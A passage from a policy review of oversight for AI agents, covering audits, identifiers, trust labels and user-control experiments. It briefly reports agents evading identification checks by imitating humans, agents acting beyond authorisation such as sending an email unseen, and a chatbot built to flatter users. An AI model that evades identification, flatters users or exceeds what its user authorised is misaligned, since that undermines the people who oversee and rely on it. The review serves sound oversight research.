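Such rules would also affect the underlying software, because a stop button is useful only if the system can stop cleanly. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since an inspector with an ordinary account can press the button and see what happens, without access to the model or the company's logs.

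Two of the features are relevant to Ana's order. With an editable memory, she could have deleted the record of her old jug, but only if she knew the agent had kept it. A user-written rule could have required the agent to ask before buying a part for an appliance for the first time. Few people would think of such a rule before something went wrong, so the operator's default rules would still matter more for most users. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might nudge its user towards approval, in which case asking the user would not be a real check.

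One study recommends starting with the features that companies have the least reason to build. Many developers already display an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few show whether a sandbox is still secure. The study also recommends that regulators test each requirement on users first, since earlier privacy rules led to consent banners that steered people towards the choice the website wanted. It catalogued features but did not measure whether any of them made users safer.

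Anthropic opposes requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that policy should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would lose business from the friction, but its usage data gives the argument some support, because many people stop approving individual actions when they have the choice. Most of the six features are compatible with this view, since they let users intervene without requiring them to do so constantly.

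### Agents without a central operator

All these measures depend on a company running the agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on its owner's computer or server. Mavračić's *Governing AI that actually listens* describes how it connects to apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, reads email, books travel and runs commands. Owners can add "skills" from a public marketplace, where malicious ones have already appeared. Mavračić writes that once someone has deployed such an agent, "central visibility disappears".

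If the owner connects the agent to a commercial model, the model's developer still receives the agent's requests, and each shop or bank sees its own dealings with the agent. But nobody except the owner has the whole record or can reliably shut the agent down.

Mavračić, founder of Symbiotic Dynamics, wants agents to carry their own machine-readable rules and check each action against them. This would help an owner who wants a well-behaved agent, but an owner with bad intentions could remove the rules because they control the computer.

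Chan and colleagues suggest instead that the companies such an agent relies on could impose checks. A cloud provider could ask customers running agents on a very large scale to prove that they keep logs. A bank could refuse agents without a recognised identifier. The agent might avoid such a check by imitating a human visitor, and a strict system could leave people dependent on a few approved operators. To reduce that dependence, Chan and colleagues suggest free, open tools for issuing identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Under such a scheme, Ana's agent could run at home and still prove to a shop whose agent it was.

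### Amazon, Perplexity and the use of identifiers

Companies can have commercial reasons to demand that AI agents identify themselves, or to avoid identifying their own. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an optional agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged the agent did this without identifying itself as AI and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

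On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's systems while the case continued. An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws because the person using the agent, not Perplexity, was "accessing" Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as writing that the ban "would impair consumer choice". The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

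The decision depended on how data moves. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared this to a browser filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon argued that an agent does far more than a browser. The court did not settle which comparison was better.

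Cooley stresses that the ruling is preliminary and covers only the anti-hacking laws. Amazon could still rely on its terms of service, and an agent company might lose a similar case if its own servers contacted the website or if it controlled its agent more closely. That risk gives agent companies a reason to route traffic through the user's computer, which may make it hard for a shop to tell the agent from the customer.

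Shops will struggle to investigate a run of wrong orders if they cannot recognise agents, but they could also use identification to turn away agents that ignore advertisements and filter for the cheapest products. A regulator could require agents to identify themselves while limiting the grounds on which a large shop may refuse them. Without those limits, agent companies would have a strong incentive to evade the identification requirement.

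### Monitoring and privacy

An agent's operator can also collect a lot of private data from the screenshots. A screenshot of a logged-in shopping account may include a home address and years of purchases. The March order would have required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, but the appeals court lifted it. As people use agents for more tasks, the agents' logs record more of their users' lives, and a government could misuse those logs as easily as a company could.

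Chan and colleagues propose limiting how many records an outsider receives and how detailed they are. A regulator might get totals, records without names or, if it has a good reason, records that identify a person. It might search only with approved queries, or ask for a specific file.

Privacy protection can limit what an operator learns about how its agents are used, as Anthropic's study illustrates. Its staff could not read the underlying conversations to check Claude's classifications. Its system also dropped any group of activities that involved too few customers, so a rare and dangerous use would not have appeared in the results. Such a system describes ordinary use well but is less useful to auditors, who often need to find the exceptions.

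Complete records may also become harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. Operators therefore need to check the results of an agent's work, such as the contents of a parcel, as well as the agent's account.

### What a regulator or auditor would need from operators

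For an agent that it hosts, the platform operator is usually the only party that can connect the user's request to every later step, and do so for thousands of users. It also knows about near misses, such as blocked payments and orders that users cancelled in time, which rarely lead to a complaint. An outside body would not need all of this data:

| What the operator holds | What an outside body could request | What that would help establish |
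|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions, from request to result | A random sample that the auditor draws | How often the agent gets things wrong |
| The total number of runs | Monthly counts for each type of task | Whether 40 complaints point to a common fault or a rare one |
| Blocked actions, interruptions and rejected approvals | Counts, with some examples | Which failures users or monitors are catching |
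| Changes to models, tools and permissions | A dated list of versions | Whether an update caused the fault |
| Records across all customers | The result of an approved search | Whether other people had the same problem |

The auditor should choose which sessions to review, because an operator could pick flattering ones. OpenAI itself selected the first set of transcripts METR received. Sampling also protects privacy. If an operator handles a million orders a month, a sample of 1,000 exposes only 0.1% of them and would include about 20 mistakes if the agent got 2% wrong. The auditor might have to ask some customers whether they received what they wanted, since a log may show a wrong order as a success.

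A sample of that size is almost useless for finding rare faults. A fault in one order out of 100,000 would affect about ten people a month, and the sample would have only a 1% chance of including any of them. To find those people, someone has to search all the records for orders that resemble a known case. The operator could run the search and hand over only the matches, so the auditor never sees the other customers' data.

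The auditor then has to trust the operator's search. To test it, the auditor could open ordinary accounts, place 50 orders without warning and later request a search that should find them all. If the operator returned only 45, the auditor would know the logs or the search were incomplete. The operator would also have to keep its logs long enough for the test, and for complaints like Ana's, which may arrive after the usual 30 days.

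## Experiments on whether signs of oversight raise trust

An auditor may check thousands of an agent's orders, but a customer like Ana sees at most a badge on the agent's page. Researchers have tested whether such signs change what people think of AI systems, mostly by asking about invented products. Fewer have measured whether the signs change what people do, and the tests rarely involve an agent.

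Many of these studies report effects as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### The first label studies

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one everyday use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one with higher stakes, such as loan approval. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that companies earn by passing an outside audit on 35 criteria, and asked them to rate the same systems again with the label.

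Trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the everyday ones. Willingness to use the systems rose from 53 to 61 and from 72 to 76, respectively. People still trusted a certified high-stakes system less than an uncertified everyday one. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, calculated by dividing each average change by the spread of the changes. Dividing instead by the spread of the first ratings, which is closer to what studies of separate groups do, gives 0.18 to 0.30.

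The study had no control group. Everyone rated the systems, answered questions about the label and then rated the systems again, so many participants could probably guess which answer the researchers expected. Although 81% preferred an AI with a label, only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns. In interviews with 12 other people, some wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label did not cover. A badge about data protection would not give Ana that information either.

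In the preregistered online study *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals had no general effect on trust in an AI system. Seals raised trust only among people who trusted the institution behind them. This resembles the conditional trust in the game-theory models, but trusting an institution is different from knowing that it does its job. Participants most wanted seals for mathematical verification, although they understood those seals the least.

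### Newer labels

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues report three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. They randomly assigned people to see a label or no label, so each experiment had a control group. The first two used an invented system that decides which job applicants get an interview, and the third added university admissions, music and television series. They measured "cognitive" trust (whether the system seems competent), "affective" trust (whether it seems to care about the person) and intention to use the system, all on seven-point scales.

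In the largest experiment, the label made a clear difference:

| Measure | With label | Without label | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 5.06 | 4.27 | 0.7 |
| Affective trust | 4.69 | 3.75 | 0.8 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 0.4 |

The effect was about the same for high and low stakes. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain badge did.

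Part of the gap in the largest experiment may come from the comparison group, who read that their system "has not received a certification label", which a company would be unlikely to announce on its own page. The first two experiments, whose volunteers were recruited mainly through social media, also found strong effects without such a notice, so it can't be the full explanation. All three experiments are also limited because participants rated the system's competence immediately after reading that experts had checked it, and had nothing at stake if they rated it too highly.

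A label can also hurt competitors that lack one. People who had seen a certified system rated their cognitive trust in an uncertified one about 0.3 points lower than people who had not, and their intention to use it was lower by about as much. An honest start-up that could not yet afford an audit might lose customers this way.

Without such a reminder, people seem to treat a missing label as neutral. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested how 100 people responded to fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust, intention to use and the price people thought fair all rose with the level on the label. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a medium one. If labels are voluntary, the maker of a poor shopping agent can therefore leave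 its label off and have it trusted about as much as an agent with a medium label.

People trust some kinds of certificate more than others. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found that self-certification and codes of conduct had a negligible effect on perceived trustworthiness. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for the company's management system. For low-risk uses, the management certificate appeared to work best. If Ana regards shopping as low-risk, she may be most reassured by a management certificate, even though it gives her the least information about wrong orders.

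The wording of a label can also affect how people see an AI. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but "trustworthy" made the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent. A "trustworthy" badge could lead Ana to credit her agent with good intentions that no audit has tested.

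### A robo-advisor with a mathematical proof

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input. It could show, for example, that an investment program never recommends a risky portfolio to someone who has asked for a safe one. Testing covers only the cases someone tried, so a proof is much stronger evidence than most certificates, at least for the property it covers.

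Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether customers respond to that difference. In their online experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it an advisor should invest for them. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisors. The named certifier was TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars.

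| Advisor | Trust (1–5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust and the sums invested did not differ significantly across the three AI advisors. If certificates and proofs had no effect, about half of such experiments would still show differences in investment at least this large (p = 0.54).

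Tausch and colleagues nevertheless point to the higher median for the verified advisor and suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing. The evidence for this is weak. People tended to enter round sums, so a few who chose €80,000 instead of €50,000 could move the median a long way. The averages differ by about €4,300 (d = 0.14), and the experiment had too few participants to detect an effect that small, so it leaves open whether proofs make people invest slightly more.

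It is unclear why trust rose in the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues but not in this one. The text about TÜV warned that certification did not ensure that the advisor functioned correctly, and this caveat may have offset the reassurance. But trust did not rise with the text about the proof either, which promised "formal guarantees" of correct functioning. Tausch and colleagues also mention a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system enough. That would fit the Swiss survey's larger gains for high-stakes uses, where trust started lower, but it fits this experiment less well because trust in the unchecked advisor was only moderate.

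The proof's one clear effect was that people who saw the verified advisor felt they understood it better (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95), although they had learned almost nothing about how it chose investments. That feeling could be harmful if it stopped them from asking about those choices.

People who reported more trust invested more, but reported trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the sums. The investments were also hypothetical, so the experiment compares two kinds of statement more than it compares statements with behaviour. A person investing their own savings might read the certificate more carefully, or ignore it and choose a human.

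### Results outweigh certificates

At the end of the robo-advisor experiment, half of the participants learned that their advisor had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The resulting difference in trust (d = 1.25) was far larger than the effect of any certificate or proof, although participants had read that market conditions were partly responsible for the returns.

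Ana may judge her agent the same way. If it gets one order in ten wrong, her first order still has a 90% chance of being right, and that success may reassure her more than an audit of 1,000 orders.

An experiment with 644 people went further by having them use the AI, which identified bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consulting company's summary of the experiment, reports that a certificate raised trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After use, the system's reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. When a certified system performed badly, people felt more let down, which reduced their trust. These figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than the others.

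The certificate also helped people follow correct advice from an unreliable system more often, though appropriate reliance also requires catching the wrong answers.

### AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn that oversight may be missing. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, each of whom read three short descriptions of government work: one on taxes, one on welfare benefits and one on bail. A description presented the work as done by people, as done with AI that brought benefits, or as done with AI that brought the same benefits and one added risk. The three risks were:

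- **dependency**: the government loses the staff and skills to do without the AI
- **contestability**: people may be unable to challenge its decisions effectively
- **assessability**: nobody can easily see how it reaches them.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on seven-point scales. Reading only about the benefits raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations), but it also raised the sense of losing control by 0.36 points (0.25 standard deviations).

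Adding any of the three risks to the text lowered trust below its level for work done by people, even though the text still listed the benefits. Participants' sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, an effect of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Between 66% and 71% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

The three risks had almost identical effects, so it is hard to tell whether people responded to the specific risk or to bad news in general. In a pre-test with 301 people, each paragraph changed the belief it was meant to change. For example, the one on contestability made people less confident that they could challenge an unfair decision. But a comparison with an unrelated risk, such as the AI going over budget, would have been a better test.

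The experiment also didn't test whether oversight would restore trust, because no group read that an independent body checked the AI or that a person heard appeals. "Control" meant citizens' control over government, which is broader than Ana's ability to stop an order. Still, the experiment suggests a drawback to advertising an agent's benefits without saying who can correct it, because the sense of lost control grew even when the news was good.

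### Warnings that change opinions

Some labels warn users about a system instead of reassuring them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on a chatbot they had instructed to take the user's side. The 2,610 participants discussed a conflict in their own lives with the chatbot over eight turns.

A quarter of them saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything. The other two had these effects, in Cohen's d:

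| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

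People who saw a warning thought less of the chatbot, but they were not significantly less convinced that they were in the right, or significantly more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings, such as feeling understood, that the warnings did not change. People may also believe that flattery affects others but not themselves.

The gap between opinion and influence is less certain than the title implies. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right (−0.09) is almost as large as the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11), though only the second is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and the data cannot rule out an effect slightly above that threshold on people's belief that they were in the right. The stronger warning almost certainly had no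 useful effect, however, on their intention to repair the conflict.

The experiment tested a chatbot that gave advice, so the results may not carry over to an agent that acts. An agent's influence would show in which of its proposed orders Ana approves, and an order for the wrong filter doesn't flatter her. But the experiment is a good reason to measure approvals directly. If a warning lowered Ana's trust score but she still approved every order, a regulator that looked only at the score would think the warning had worked.

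### The missing comparison of overseers

No published experiment appears to compare a government regulator, a private auditor and a platform operator as the overseer of the same AI agent. The closest evidence is that a seal's effect depends on trust in its issuer, and that self-certification has little effect. The second finding suggests that people would discount a platform's checks on its own agents, but it may not apply to a platform's checks on agents built by other companies. Surveys about which overseer people would prefer again measure opinion.

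An experiment could fill the gap with a shopping agent and small sums of real money. Participants would receive a budget and have the agent place 40 orders. They could pay 2 cents to check each order, which would reveal any mistake in time to fix it. An unchecked wrong order would cost them 40 cents. Checking would therefore save money on average if the agent got more than one order in twenty wrong, as in Ana's case.

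The agent would choose wrongly in 10% of orders. A careful overseer would stop four-fifths of those mistakes, leaving 2%, and a lax one would stop none. With three kinds of overseer, each either careful or lax, and one group without an overseer, the experiment needs seven groups:

| Overseer | Wrong orders that get through | Best choice for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Check |
| Regulator, auditor or platform; careful | 2% | Don't check |
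| Regulator, auditor or platform; lax | 10% | Check |

Every overseer would have the same powers and a similar badge, so that they differed only in identity and diligence. Participants could click on the badge to see how many planted mistakes the overseer had caught in a trial run. The researchers would record who clicked, who checked which orders and how much trust people reported.

If participants checked as rarely under lax overseers as under careful ones, they would be responding to the badge alone. If they checked less under a regulator than under an auditor with the same record, they would be responding to who the overseer was. Reported trust could also differ between groups that checked equally often, which would be a cleaner test of the gap between what people say and what they do than the robo-advisor experiment.

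Participants would also learn from the wrong orders, and the robo-advisor results suggest that this experience would soon influence them more than the badge. The researchers should therefore withhold the results of unchecked orders among the first 20, and analyse those 20 orders separately. They could then use repeated choices to measure how quickly experience replaces the badge as a basis for trust.

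With about 250 people per group, or 1,750 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12.5 percentage points in the share who check most orders. That difference is one user in eight, which is enough to keep a regulator honest in the game-theory example with cheap enforcement if those users respond to the quality of oversight. Testing whether diligence matters more for one kind of overseer than for another would take about twice as many people per group.

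## Experiments on user control and customisation

A badge shows Ana that someone else is watching her agent, whereas her $50 rule gives her some control over it. Researchers have tested whether such control makes people trust AI or hand more work to it, but their studies often merge customisation and personalisation with intervention, in which the user approves, corrects or undoes a particular action.

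A rule that named the new jug would have excluded the wrong filters. A request for approval would have given Ana one chance to notice the mistake. With less personalisation, the agent would not have known about the old jug.

### How little control is enough

The best-known experiments on this question predate AI agents. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well high-school students had done on a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

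In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did. People who had these options also forecast more accurately, because more of them relied on the model.

The second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much freedom they needed:

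| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, although 2 percentiles is only about a ninth of the model's average error. Even control that could correct very little therefore made people more willing to use the model. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could change them, so the effect is not limited to machines.

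In a third experiment, everyone used the same model, but only some participants were free to adjust its forecasts. Those participants were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was better at forecasting than they were, and more likely to choose it again.

This result was good for the participants because the model forecast better than they did. It would be bad for Ana if a small amount of control persuaded her to rely on an agent that made many mistakes. The experiments also had participants correct individual results rather than set rules for the model to follow.

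### An agent that speaks for its user

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied intervention and personalisation separately. Each of the 450 American participants had an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family holiday. The other members of the chat were also software. Beforehand, participants supplied real information about themselves and marked some of it as private from the group.

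Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people to each of nine versions of the agent, which combined three settings for personal information with three for user approval. The agent could use all of a person's information, everything except the marked items, or nothing personal. It either needed approval for every message, asked only when a separate AI model detected something sensitive, or sent everything while the user watched. The researchers call the second approval setting "risk-contingent".

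The following differences in trust and privacy concern come from their regressions and are in points on seven-point scales. People in the comparison group approved every message from an agent that knew everything.

| What the agent could use | User approves every message | Agent asks when it detects a risk | Agent never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Trust 0; concern 0 | Trust +0.49; concern −0.79 | Trust −0.09; concern −0.23 |
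| Everything except marked items | Trust +0.88; concern −1.39 | Trust +0.65; concern −1.45 | Trust +0.86; concern −1.75 |
| Nothing personal | Trust +0.97; concern −2.07 | Trust +0.87; concern −1.04 | Trust +0.65; concern −1.44 |

Asking selectively helped when the agent had complete information. Willingness to use the agent also rose, but not significantly. An agent that never asked did no better or worse than one that always asked.

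Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that selective requests soften the harm personalisation does to trust, but the advantage disappears in the other two rows. When the agent knew nothing personal, people whose agent asked selectively were about one point more worried than people who approved every message, probably because the agent had almost nothing sensitive to ask about and so sent its messages without asking. Keeping the marked items from the agent raised trust more than any change in who approved the messages.

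### Feeling in control

The people who approved every message had the most control, but they did not always feel that they did. When the agent knew everything, people whose agent asked selectively rated their control over personal information 0.48 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who approved every message. The questions included who could see the information and what the agent revealed.

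Zhang and colleagues argue that selective requests raised trust because they made participants feel more in control. In their statistical model, perceived control accounted for 0.20 points of the increase in trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.39, which is only just distinguishable from zero. Participants also rated control and trust in the same survey after using the agent, so people who trusted it for other reasons may have felt more in control as a result. To test the mechanism, a researcher would have to change how much control participants feel they have while keeping the agent's behaviour the same.

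People given more control did feel more in control when nothing sensitive was at stake. The share who felt in control was highest (86%) among those who approved every message from an agent without access to the marked items, and lowest (42%) among those who could only watch an agent with access to everything. More control therefore sometimes makes people feel more in control, but not always, perhaps because approving messages stops being reassuring when they contain something the person wanted to hide.

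The study also measured whether people noticed leaks. Every agent that knew everything revealed at least one marked item. Of the 50 people in each group, 34 noticed this when the agent asked selectively, 31 when they approved every message, and 29 when they could only watch. The paper presents this as evidence that selective requests improve oversight, but a difference of three people could easily be chance. Fewer people removed at least one sensitive item with selective requests (28 of the 34 who noticed) than when they approved every message (30 of the 31 who noticed).

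### Editing plans and approving steps

Users can also intervene before an agent starts work. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant that wrote a plan for a task and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The six tasks included paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

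The assistant's original plans were sound for three tasks and faulty for the other three. A faulty plan might, for example, put two actions into one step, so the agent might carry out only one. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan and the result. An answer counted as well calibrated if the participant trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a wrong one. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have been right half the time.

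Involving people helped to repair faulty plans and execution mistakes, but it did not make their trust better calibrated. He et al. suggest that this was because the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Taking part also increased people's mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5. A newer model would probably write fewer faulty plans, but the remaining faults may be harder to spot. If Ana's agent had shown her the plan "find the filters she usually buys and order three packs", she might well have approved it.

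### Undoing what a shopping agent has done

The experiment closest to Ana's case is *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), in which 72 people completed three tasks in a mock online shop while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each person used one assistant that only recommended products and another that filled the basket, applied coupons and chose the shipping. Participants could undo or edit anything the second assistant did. Half of them received only brief messages, while the others also saw a preview of each action and a short reason for it.

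With brief messages, the assistant that acted saved about 26 seconds on a task of roughly three minutes. People trusted it less than the assistant that only recommended, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control, by 0.61 points, and more uneasy, by 0.75. The odds of their reversing one of its choices were three times as high, perhaps partly because an assistant that only recommends leaves less to reverse.

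With previews and reasons, however, people trusted the acting assistant about 0.6 points more than the recommending one and felt about equally in control. They also looked at the basket sooner after the assistant had changed it. Despite the extra trust, they were no less likely to reverse its choices.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The paper reports an average of 5.18 for perceived transparency on what it describes as a five-point scale, which is impossible. The experiment also does not show whether an undo button raises trust, because it did not test an assistant that acted without offering one. Participants did not pay for anything, so a mistake cost them no money.

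### What people will give up for the final say

People may care less about control when they have to give up something else for it. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which people chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each option either gave the participant the final say or acted automatically, and each promised a better or a worse result. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the samples described in the paper add up to 631.

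The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences came from what the algorithm offered:

| Decision | Final say | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Investing part of one's income (imaginary) | 1.4% | 25.5% |
| Investing £1 (real) | 0.5% (not significant) | 24.8% |
| Finding a date (imaginary) | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The results for the human expert were similar. In the investment experiments, the better option promised a return of 21% and the worse one 3%, a gap large enough to outweigh most other considerations. Participants who invested real money also had only £1 at stake, so the power to cancel the investment was worth little to them. The experiments show that the importance of control depends on the decision, but with so little at stake and such a large gap in returns, they don't show that people would give up control over their savings. Choosing a date is a matter of taste,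 and people may doubt that anyone else can judge the result for them.

Buying a filter is more like investing in this respect, because a filter either fits or does not. Ana might care more about making the final decision if the agent were choosing a present for a friend.

Business users also gave a stop button little weight when they compared whole designs. In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, three researchers at the business software company SAP (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) showed 107 people pairs of screens for an agent that plans how to load lorries, and asked which they preferred. Over 1,139 choices, detailed information about the agent's reasoning, data and next steps made people 38 percentage points more likely to choose a screen. A warning on low-confidence recommendations added 22 points, and a button to stop or pause the agent added 5, an effect that narrowly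 missed statistical significance.

Yet respondents to a smaller survey in the same project had ranked human control as the most important principle, and 86% had wanted to be able to intervene or override. The two results are compatible, because a stop button is useful only when something goes wrong, and participants in the experiment saw only a picture of a screen. People may also assume that any business software has a stop button. A regulator should therefore not treat the 5 points as a measure of how useful the button is.

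### What people hand over

In most of these studies, participants gave opinions or made hypothetical choices. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, instead recorded what 73 students did on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group worked by hand, a second could also use an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. All completed the same 16 tasks, which included reading, creating, changing and deleting records.

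Students used the assistant no less for deletions than for other tasks, which suggests that they did not adjust their use to the risk. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deletions, 0.39 for reading, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for changing records, and these differences were not significant. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation. Some students hardly used the assistant even when instructed to rely on it.

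Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages cannot distinguish a careful request from a careless one. The students were also deleting records as part of an assigned task, so a mistake would probably have had little consequence for them. The researchers still sensibly conclude that, since users may not hold back from risky requests, the agent itself should provide previews, confirmations and ways to reverse its actions.

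### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) describe "delegation regret", in which a user regrets that an agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even though its work was acceptable. Suppose Ana's agent had bought the right filters but had also signed her up for monthly deliveries to get a discount. She might have no complaint about the filters and still wish the agent had asked first.

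The study observed 20 computer science students as they used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The sample is too small and uniform to show how common such regret is, but the students' comments explain what they objected to. The agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the students first. Several thought the email was good but still wanted to see it before it went out. One student who had told the agent to send it still wrote that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions", because they might have wanted to add or remove something. Others were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it.

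The students were calmer about a higher-stakes task, in which the agent identified the final version of an assignment for submission. They could check its answer before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues infer that people want to approve an action more when it is irreversible and others will see it than when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but the email task differed from the others in several ways. Students also rated its result lowest, so some of their unhappiness may have been about quality.

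### Do requests for approval protect anyone?

Some of these results support the objection that controls create false confidence. People thought better of a model when they could adjust its forecasts, by up to 10 percentiles or without limit, even though the model had not changed. Editing plans didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones. Of the 50 people who approved every message in the group chat, 19 failed to notice that the agent had revealed something they had marked as private.

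Critics also say that constant requests for approval tire users until they approve everything. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason people who approved every message did not feel more in control. However, each agent in their experiment sent only five messages, which is unlikely to tire anyone. Better evidence on fatigue comes from everyday use, where experienced users often stop approving individual actions.

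A common reply to both objections is that an agent should ask only before risky or irreversible steps. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for agents built on its models, a user would face eight requests per 1,000 actions instead of a thousand, and could give each one much more attention.

The group-chat experiment supports a modest version of this reply. When the agent had full information, people preferred selective requests to constant ones, and about as many removed a leak with either kind. But with 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference in leak removal in either direction. It does not show that selective requests make users better at catching mistakes.

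Selective requests also depend on the software that triggers them. The detector in the experiment caught 84% of the leaks and rarely raised false alarms. At that rate, an agent that asks selectively would go ahead with about one in six risky actions without asking. People who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent 0.58 points less. The researchers also replaced 11 participants whose agents had missed a leak and never given a correct warning, so the published results exclude the cases where the method failed completely.

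A rule that makes the agent ask only before irreversible or expensive actions might have let Ana's order through, because the agent was about to spend just $46 on something she could probably return. A better rule would also make the agent ask when it is unsure what the user wants, such as which jug she means.

### What researchers have tested about customisation

Very little of this evidence concerns rules that users set in advance:

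| Study | What the researchers varied | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | How far people could change a forecast | Intervention |
| Zhang and colleagues | Who approved messages; what the agent knew | Intervention and personalisation; one version came close to customisation |
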